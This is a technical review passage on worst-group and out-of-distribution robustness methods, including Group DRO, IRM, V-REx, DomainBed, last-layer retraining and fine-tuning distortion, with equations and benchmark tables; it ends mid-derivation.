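Group DRO is a form of distributionally robust optimisation in which the possible test distributions are all the mixtures of the training groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Switching abruptly to the worst group at every step can make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight q_g and raise it gradually when the group's loss ℓ_g is high:

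$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\exp(\eta_q\,\ell_g)}{\sum_{h}q_{h}\exp(\eta_q\,\ell_{h})}$$

Here η_q sets how fast the group weights q_g change. An ordinary gradient step then updates the network, with each group's loss weighted by q_g.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on the other three groups. With equal starting weights and η_q = 0.01, a value that *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification via KL-Regularised Group Distributionally Robust* (2026) uses for CT scans, the weights change as follows if the losses stay the same:

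| Step | Weight on waterbirds on land | Weight on each other group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 50 | 46.3% | 17.9% |
| 100 | 69.0% | 10.3% |
| 200 | 93.7% | 2.1% |

In ordinary training, waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, their share of the images. Group DRO increases this weight, which should reduce their loss, and stops increasing it once another group has a higher loss.

If one group stays difficult, it can receive nearly all the weight. The CT study therefore penalises weights that are far from equal, as does *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026). The penalty is a constant times the KL divergence between the weights and equal weights. In the example above, a constant of 1 would reduce the best weight for the failing group from 100% to 69%.

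### Results with standard and strong regularisation

For the image datasets, Sagawa and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In the standard setting, they used weight decay of λ = 0.0001 and trained until the network fitted the data. For strong weight decay, they raised λ to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, and lowered the learning rate to keep training stable. For early stopping, they trained for one pass through the image data or three through MultiNLI.

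| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary, average | Group DRO, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight decay | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
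| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, Group DRO had almost the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training on CelebA and MultiNLI. It helped on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly there too. With strong regularisation, Group DRO was far more accurate than ordinary training on the worst group in both image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds, and lost at most about 3 points of average accuracy. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped, but no weight-decay setting between 0.01 and 10 did.

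### Why the objective needs regularisation

With standard regularisation, the ordinary networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. Once the loss is close to zero on every example, the average and worst-group losses are too, so a network that is optimal for one objective is nearly optimal for the other. The gradients are also tiny, and changing the group weights has little effect on the network.

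The failure appears only on new images, because a network can fit 56 waterbirds on land by memorising them, without learning to ignore the background. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found that networks often fitted the minority groups perfectly in training but had a worst-group test accuracy near zero.

Strong regularisation stops the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which errors remain. In ordinary training, misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers average training accuracy by only 1.2 points. With strong weight decay, the ordinarily trained network correctly classified 35.7% of its worst group's training images on Waterbirds, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. Regularisation also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of Group DRO's advantage carried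 over to new images. Without a worst-group objective, the same regularisation lowered worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%.

Even with strong weight decay, models overfit small groups more than large ones. Group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test on the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to push the small group's loss lower. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

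The groups used in group DRO do not have to match the shortcut exactly. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, making 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

### Balancing the data instead

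Balancing the training data can provide some of this benefit without a new objective. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) randomly discarded examples until every group was the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this left only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for their version of Group DRO. Across four datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% for balancing and 80.5% for Group DRO.

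Balancing also depended much less on regularisation than Group DRO did. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, Group DRO lost 10.3 points on average and balancing lost 1.5. The behaviour of linear models may explain the difference. If a linear classifier can separate the training data and has no regularisation, long training leads it to the boundary with the widest margin. Reweighting the examples doesn't move that boundary, although removing some of them can.

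MultiNLI was the exception, with 78.0% for Group DRO and 68.9% for balancing. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are a useful shortcut in only a small share of the sentence pairs, so removing the correlation helps too little to make up for the discarded data.

Ordinary training did better than Sagawa's figures suggest when Idrissi and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Its worst-group accuracy reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. But choosing settings this way requires group labels for the validation set. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, every method, including Group DRO, lost 10 to 25 points on the worst group. It therefore makes sense for a developer who can label only some of the data to label the validation set first.

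### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on unusual backgrounds may still have learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. An ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any images of landbirds on water or waterbirds on land, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned the features for recognising birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

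Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), keeps those features and replaces the last layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Take held-out examples with equal numbers from every group, and compute their features with the network frozen.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new linear classifier to these features.
4. Repeat step 3 on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

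Regularisation matters here too, because on Waterbirds the new layer is trained on about 500 images, each with 2,048 features. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%.

The table shows the worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues report and the group labels each method needs. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first misclassified.

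| Method | Group labels for training data | Group labels for validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| JTT | None | To choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Balanced subsampling | All | To choose settings | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| DFR | None | To train the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
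| Group DRO | All | To choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

DFR closed the whole gap between ordinary training and Group DRO on Waterbirds, nearly all of it on CelebA and about three quarters on MultiNLI. Part of its success comes from the held-out data. The balanced Waterbirds set contains roughly 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead retrained the last layer on a balanced part of the training data, worst-group accuracy fell to 90.2%, 80.7% and 71.5%, respectively.

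In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layers of networks that had been trained with Group DRO. On Waterbirds, these networks reached 90% worst-group accuracy, compared with 91.1% for ordinarily trained networks whose last layers were also retrained. On the other datasets, retraining reduced the advantage of group methods over ordinary training to 1 or 2 points at most. Group DRO had mainly improved the last layer, and the same was largely true of regularisation. On CelebA, a network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

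Whether the features are good enough depends on the data and on pretraining. Without ImageNet pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data. They found that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

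### Larger pretrained models and unknown groups

Better pretraining raises the scores further. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA by applying ordinary training and DFR to ConvNeXt, a newer image network pretrained on about 22,000 classes. When they skipped training on the Waterbirds training set and only fitted a last layer to the balanced data, the network still reached 94%. Many of the bird species were already among its pretraining classes, so a high Waterbirds score is weak evidence of how a large model would handle an unfamiliar subject.

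Newer work tries to do without group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses memorisation to find the minority examples. After training, Kumar applies a fixed change to each training input and checks whether the prediction flips. Predictions flip much more often for memorised examples than for those that follow the shortcut. Rebalancing the data with the inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true group labels. This achieves about four fifths of the gain from true labels without labelling any groups, even for validation.

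Without group labels, it is also hard to tell whether a method has worked. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses accuracy on the worst class as a substitute for accuracy on the worst group. This can hide a failing group if the validation data has the same mix of groups as the training data. Only 5% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set are on land, so a model that misclassified all the waterbirds on land could still be right on 95% of waterbirds.

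There is less evidence for large language models. Many recent papers, such as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), still test on ResNet-50 and BERT. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which adds group reweighting to supervised fine-tuning, supports Sagawa's conclusion about regularisation. It treats weight decay as part of the method, gives a useful range of roughly 0.05 to 0.15, and often favours higher values when there are many small groups. It also recommends waiting until at least the second pass through the data to start reweighting, because early losses are a poor guide to which groups are really difficult.

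In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from human preferences. They planted spurious patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data for mathematics, instruction-following and document-based questions. The models often, but not always, did worse with more spurious data, and no method was best on every task.

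## Penalties for differences between training domains: the DomainBed comparison

In the Waterbirds tests, Group DRO required someone to identify the shortcut and label the images by it. Often a developer knows only where each example came from, such as a hospital or camera, and penalties for differences between training domains need only this information. They are based on the assumption that a relationship that holds in every training domain will also hold in a new one, and that one that varies between them will probably vary again.

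*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with pictures of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another country do. Grass is a good sign of a cow in both sets, but more reliable in the second, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Ordinary training pools and shuffles the two sets, and so discards the information about which correlations vary.

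### Invariant risk minimisation, V-REx and CORAL

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features Φ on which the same final classifier w is the best possible one in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every domain } e$$

R_e is the average loss in domain e. A small regression problem from the same paper shows what the condition excludes. A variable x₁ causes y, and y causes x₂. The noise in x₁ and y has a variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The best prediction of y from both variables is 0.09x₁ + 0.91x₂ in the first domain and 0.05x₁ + 0.95x₂ in the second, so no single rule is best in both. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁ itself in both domains. It is less accurate in the training domains than a prediction from both variables, but it still works in a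 new domain where something else has altered x₂.

The exact problem is too hard to solve for a neural network because each condition contains another optimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here Φ is the whole network and w is a number that multiplies its output. If making the network slightly more or less confident would lower the loss in some domain, the gradient for that domain is not zero and the penalty is positive.

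Risk extrapolation compares the losses themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise the variance of the loss across the m training domains, a method they call V-REx:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

The original formula sums the losses instead of averaging them, which only changes the scale of β. Training with the penalty can raise the loss in the easiest domain, bringing it closer to the losses in the others.

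CORAL ignores the labels and compares the features. It penalises differences in their means μ and covariance matrices C between each pair of training domains:

$$\lambda\sum_{d<e}\Big(\|\mu_d-\mu_e\|^2+\|C_d-C_e\|_F^2\Big)$$

‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Matching features in this way causes problems when class proportions differ between domains. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other. Any feature that detects pneumonia has a different mean at each hospital, so CORAL would penalise it.

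### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST digits that they coloured red or green to create a shortcut. The model has to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.

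A model that relies on colour alone has error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 in training, with a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. A model that relies on shape has an error rate of 0.25 in both domains, so the variance is zero. Using error rates as the loss, the V-REx objective is

$$\text{colour: } 0.15+0.0025\,\beta\qquad\qquad\text{shape: } 0.25$$

Shape has the lower value once β exceeds 40 (or 80 if the errors are summed). In the test domain, colour has an error rate of 0.90, while shape's is still 0.25. Group DRO would select colour, because colour's worst training error is 0.20, lower than shape's 0.25.

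The IRM penalty also separates the two models. A colour model with 85% confidence is underconfident in one training domain, where the derivative of its loss with respect to w is about −0.09, and overconfident in the other, where the derivative is about +0.09. For a shape model with 75% confidence, the derivative is zero in both domains.

Krueger and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Training | Training domains | Test domain |
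|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM and V-REx both came close to the accuracy of a network trained on images without colour. But these results used settings chosen by tuning on the test domain, which a developer could not do. Accuracy also depends on when the penalty starts. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022), IRM reached 52.5% and V-REx 55.2% when the penalty applied from the start of training, compared with 69.7% and 71.6% when it applied only after a period of ordinary training.

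The two methods fail in different circumstances. Krueger and colleagues made the training domains differ in other ways, such as how common each digit was. With the strongest differences, none of 340 random settings of IRM did better than guessing, while between 2% and 24% of the V-REx settings did. V-REx does poorly when one domain is noisier than the others, because the only way to equalise the losses is to make worse predictions in the cleaner domains.

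*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares IRM with ordinary training on four versions of the coloured digits. When only the mix of inputs changed between domains, the two had similar error rates. IRM had lower error rates on the other three versions, although on one of them it scored 0.45, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training.

### Too few domains

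Two domains were enough for the coloured digits because there was only one shortcut. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed the case of many shortcuts. In their model, some features have the same relationship to the label in every domain, while d others, the environmental features, have one that varies. If the observed data is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant classifier when there are more than d training domains. With d or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, and there is a classifier that uses only those features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

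Suppose two environmental features have equal noise. For the positive class, their means are (1, 3) in one training domain and (3, 1) in the other, and for the negative class the signs are reversed. Each feature's mean differs between the domains, but their sum has a mean of 4 in both, so it passes IRM's test. In a new domain with means of (−1, −2), the sum predicts the wrong class. A third training domain with means of (1, 1) would have ruled out the sum, because no combination of the two features has the same non-zero mean in all three.

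An image network has thousands of features, and most benchmarks provide two to five training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for non-linear data, a network can nearly minimise the penalised IRM objective and still behave like an ordinarily trained one in any domain different enough from the training domains. If the shortcuts are reversed in that domain, the network gets almost everything wrong. The same arguments apply to V-REx and similar penalties.

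Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that the number of domains IRM needs can grow in proportion to the size of the problem, though they considered this result pessimistic because two domains had been enough in their experiments. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple case in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) describes a method for which the number of domains needed grows only logarithmically if the data has some additional structure, whereas IRM and ordinary training still need a number that grows linearly under the same conditions.

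### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation and reported that most of them did better than ordinary training, but they had used different networks, data splits and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions, using a set of tools called DomainBed.

The comparison covers seven image datasets. Two are versions of MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Office-Home and DomainNet also mix photographs with drawings. VLCS combines four photograph collections, and Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals taken by cameras at different locations. Each test left one domain out of training.

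Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for every method on each left-out domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. The table gives some of the methods' accuracies on the left-out domains, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains. Mixup trains on blends of examples from different domains.

| Dataset | Ordinary | IRM | Group DRO | Mixup | CORAL |
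|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 51.9% | 51.7% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 84.1% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 69.0% | 68.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% | 47.0% | 48.9% | 46.4% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% | 33.7% | 39.6% | 41.8% |
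| Average | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.2% |

In the DomainBed comparison, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. On four datasets, their version of ordinary training also beat the best published averages they compared it with, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of the usual ResNet-18), stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. Much of the reported progress could therefore have come from weak baselines, although the result does not show that the earlier papers were wrong, since some of the rival methods might improve with the same changes.

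CORAL did slightly better in later results. On the five datasets other than MNIST, Eastwood and colleagues report averages of 64.6% for CORAL, 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.9% for V-REx and 61.6% for IRM. Most of the gap between V-REx and ordinary training comes from DomainNet, where V-REx scored 33.6% and ordinary training 40.9%.

### Choosing a model without target data

A developer without target data needs another way to choose a penalty's strength. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to make such choices, and they compared three procedures. Training-domain validation sets aside part of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the combined held-out data. Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the rest, picks the settings that do best on the omitted domains, and then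 retrains on all the training domains. Test-domain validation uses labelled data from the target domain, so it is not a legitimate option before release, but it gives an idea of how much better choices could help.

| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary, average | IRM, average | Ordinary, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
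| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The coloured-digit figures are averages over runs with each of the three domains as the target, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. IRM had a large advantage on this dataset only with test-domain validation. When colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, a model that uses only colour scores 85% on held-out training data, while one that uses only shape scores at most 75%. Training-domain validation therefore selects a model that uses colour, even if the search has produced one that ignores it. Holding out one of the two training domains for validation does not help, because the penalty depends on differences between training domains and only one remains.

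IRM's small lead in the last row also comes from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, IRM was about 1.8 points behind ordinary training, even with the help of target data.

A developer worried about the worst sites may need a measure other than average accuracy. Eastwood and colleagues propose minimising a high quantile of the loss across domains, such as the level that 90% of domains stay below. They estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the training losses. On a wildlife dataset with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing, targeting the 99% quantile cut the average test loss from 1.31 under ordinary training to 0.99, and the loss on the worst camera from 5.25 to 3.55. IRM's average loss was 1.53, so it was not competitive even with many training domains.

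### Flat minima and pretrained features

The methods that later did best on DomainBed do not compare training domains. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, credit two methods by Cha and colleagues, SWAD (2021) and MIRO (2022), with the leading results on the benchmark.

SWAD looks for weights in a flat region of the loss, where moving the weights slightly barely affects it. Suppose the training loss near its minimum w* is a(w − w*)², and in a new domain the minimum has moved by 0.1. The loss at w* is then higher in the new domain by 0.01 if a = 1 and by 1 if a = 100. Flatness therefore gives some protection against a change in the loss surface, even if we don't know in advance what the change will be.

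During training, the weights tend to move around the edges of a flat region instead of settling at its centre. SWAD averages them over every step from s to t:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{t-s+1}\sum_{k=s}^{t}\theta_k$$

The averaging starts when the loss on held-out training-domain data stops falling and ends when that loss begins to rise, so the average leaves out weights from before the network converged and after it started to overfit.

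MIRO protects what the network learned in pretraining. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained network and adds a penalty when the copy's features are hard to predict from those of the network in training. In a simplified form, for each feature j, the penalty is

$$\frac{(z_j^0-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}+\log\sigma_j^2$$

where z_j⁰ is the frozen feature, μ_j is the prediction of it, and σ_j² is a learned variance. A feature that has to change for the new task can receive a large variance, which weakens its penalty. The logarithm makes it costly to do this for every feature. The underlying assumption is that the pretrained features, learned from a much broader collection of images, already work in many domains that the fine-tuning data does not cover.

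Sazdar and colleagues check whether the training domains would change each weight in the same direction, and remove weights for which the directions differ. Networks with 80% of their weights removed kept over 98% of the full network's out-of-distribution accuracy. Those with 40% removed were more accurate than the full network.

### Unseen domains in the pretraining data

If a method works by preserving pretrained features, its score on sketches depends on how many sketches the pretraining data contained. Web-scale collections contain many drawings, paintings and clip-art images, so the pretraining data may already include the domain that a DomainBed test leaves out of fine-tuning.

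Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering a large web collection of captioned images by style. They trained CLIP models on subsets with only natural photographs or only artistic renditions, and tested them on both styles. Much of CLIP's performance on renditions depended on having seen renditions in training. Sazdar and colleagues summarise the conclusion as an "illusion" of generalisation caused by contaminated data. The finding agrees with Radford and colleagues' explanation for CLIP's poor score on handwritten digits, which was that its training data contained almost none.

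A model that has already seen sketches is still useful to a developer whose users will send sketches. But when the target data is of a kind that was rare on the web, such as images from a new medical scanner, a high score on PACS or DomainNet is weak evidence that the model will perform well.

### One perturbation for each domain

Adversarial training can also be applied to whole domains. Ordinary adversarial training finds a separate change δ for every image. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, instead look for one change per domain and add it to all of that domain's images:

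$$\min_\theta\ \sum_e\ \max_{\|\delta_e\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i\in e}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_e),y_i\big)$$

At each step, the method takes a batch from one domain, moves δ_e slightly in the direction that raises the batch's average loss, clips δ_e to the allowed size, and updates the network on the altered images.

For small ε, this is close to adding ε times the length of the average gradient in each domain. Details that differ from image to image largely cancel in that average, but a common background, such as green grass, does not. Xin and colleagues therefore expected the method to reduce reliance on backgrounds. They also showed that the method's penalty resembles IRM's, which is the square of a reweighted version of the same average.

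| Training | Coloured digits | NICO (objects in varied contexts) | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial, per image | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, per domain | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

The method beat ordinary training on all four datasets, but by half a point or less on the three with natural images. The large gain was on the coloured digits, where the figures for ordinary training and IRM are those DomainBed obtained with test-domain validation. In a direct test of backgrounds, the training images had backgrounds that matched the object's class, and the test images had random ones. The method raised accuracy only from 71.9% to 72.6%.

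### Slightly stronger shifts

A single test domain shows how a model handles one strength of shift. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained networks with more than 20 methods on clean MNIST digits and digits with faint noise, and then tested them at ten noise levels. The table shows results for a small network, using for each method the three models that did best at a noise level of 0.32. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise level is the standard deviation. The noise in training was 0.08.)

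| Method | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| V-REx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

CAD, another domain-generalisation method, was slightly ahead of Mixup at 0.32 but more than five points behind at the next step. The choice of network mattered just as much. With a ResNet-50, ordinary training scored 97.4% at 0.32 and V-REx scored 64.6%, whereas with the small network V-REx scored higher than ordinary training.

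Large pretrained models had a similar weakness. CLIP models adapted well to new tasks, sometimes with almost perfect in-distribution accuracy. But even mild shifts of a kind rarely seen in pretraining lowered their accuracy disproportionately compared with networks trained from scratch. Further training on the shift made them considerably more robust, but that requires knowing the shift in advance.

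### Video, sound and text in 2026

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, all tuned on training domains. They also trained a reference model on data from the target domain.

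| Task | Ordinary | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal and note that no method was best throughout. MBCD, for example, was best on kitchen actions but worst on motor faults. However, MOOSA and JAT both had higher averages than ordinary training in all ten comparisons with several training domains. MOOSA, which adds self-supervised puzzles such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, gained 1.0 to 8.3 points. JAT, which trains the features so that a classifier cannot tell the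 domains apart, gained 0.5 to 4.1 points. These gains are more consistent than any in the original DomainBed table, but they close only part of the gap to a model trained on the target. Every method also lost a lot of accuracy when an input was corrupted or missing.

### What a guarantee can cover

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, gives a bound on the loss in new domains for training with a regulariser. With E training domains of N examples each and a loss between 0 and M, the bound has the form

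$$R_{\text{target}}\ \le\ \hat R_{\text{train}}+s\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2EN}}+2\sqrt2\,M\,\bar d$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The stability s measures how much the average training loss can change when one training domain is replaced by another. A stronger regulariser lowers the limit on s, which matters most when there is little data, although it can also raise the training loss. The proof has a gap at this point, because it bounds the loss of a model fixed in advance and then applies the bound to a model chosen with the same data.

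The last term contains d̄, the average distance between the training and target distributions, measured by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This distance can be as large as 0.83, but once it exceeds 0.35, the last term alone is greater than M, the highest possible loss, and the bound gives no information. Neither a stronger regulariser nor more examples from the same domains can reduce that term, and the developer cannot measure it without target data.

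## Fine-tuning without damaging pretrained features

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on a narrow dataset makes it more accurate on similar data but can make it less accurate on other data, including data it used to handle well. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) measured this loss by adapting the same pretrained networks in three ways: linear probing, which trains only the final layer (the head); full fine-tuning, starting with a random head; and LP-FT, which trains the head first and then fine-tunes the whole network.

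The experiments used six training sets and ten out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets. Those on DomainNet and ImageNet started from CLIP models, and the rest started from networks pretrained on unlabelled images. All settings were chosen using in-distribution data.

| Training data | OOD test data | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, photographs from another collection | 85.1% | 82.4% | 90.7% |
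| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 82.7% | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 (broad categories, such as fruit) | Other subtypes of the same categories | 63.2% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 (animals, such as black bears) | Other subtypes, such as polar bears | 82.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, paintings and clip art | 79.7% | 55.5% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 36.6% | 32.0% | 36.8% |
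| ImageNet | Average of ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch | 58.1% | 48.1% | about 60.5% |
| **Average of the ten OOD sets** | | 66.2% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| **Average of the six in-distribution sets** | | 82.9% | 85.1% | 85.7% |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing in-distribution on five of the six datasets but lost to it on eight of the ten out-of-distribution sets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, closely resemble the original test sets. Most of the average gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, all tested with CLIP models, where linear probing led by 18 to 24 points. On the other seven sets, its lead averaged about one point.

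### How fine-tuning distorts features

A model with three weights illustrates the mechanism. It predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ represent the pretrained features and v the head. The true value of each weight is 1. Pretraining has already set b₁ and b₂ to 1, but v starts at 0.5. In the fine-tuning data, x₁ varies but x₂ is always zero.

Linear probing can change only v. It has to set v = 1 to fit the training data, and this value is also right for x₂.

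Full fine-tuning can fit the data by raising v, b₁ or both. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at these rates, where c is a positive constant:

$$\dot v=-c\,b_1(vb_1-1),\qquad \dot b_1=-c\,v(vb_1-1),\qquad \dot b_2=0$$

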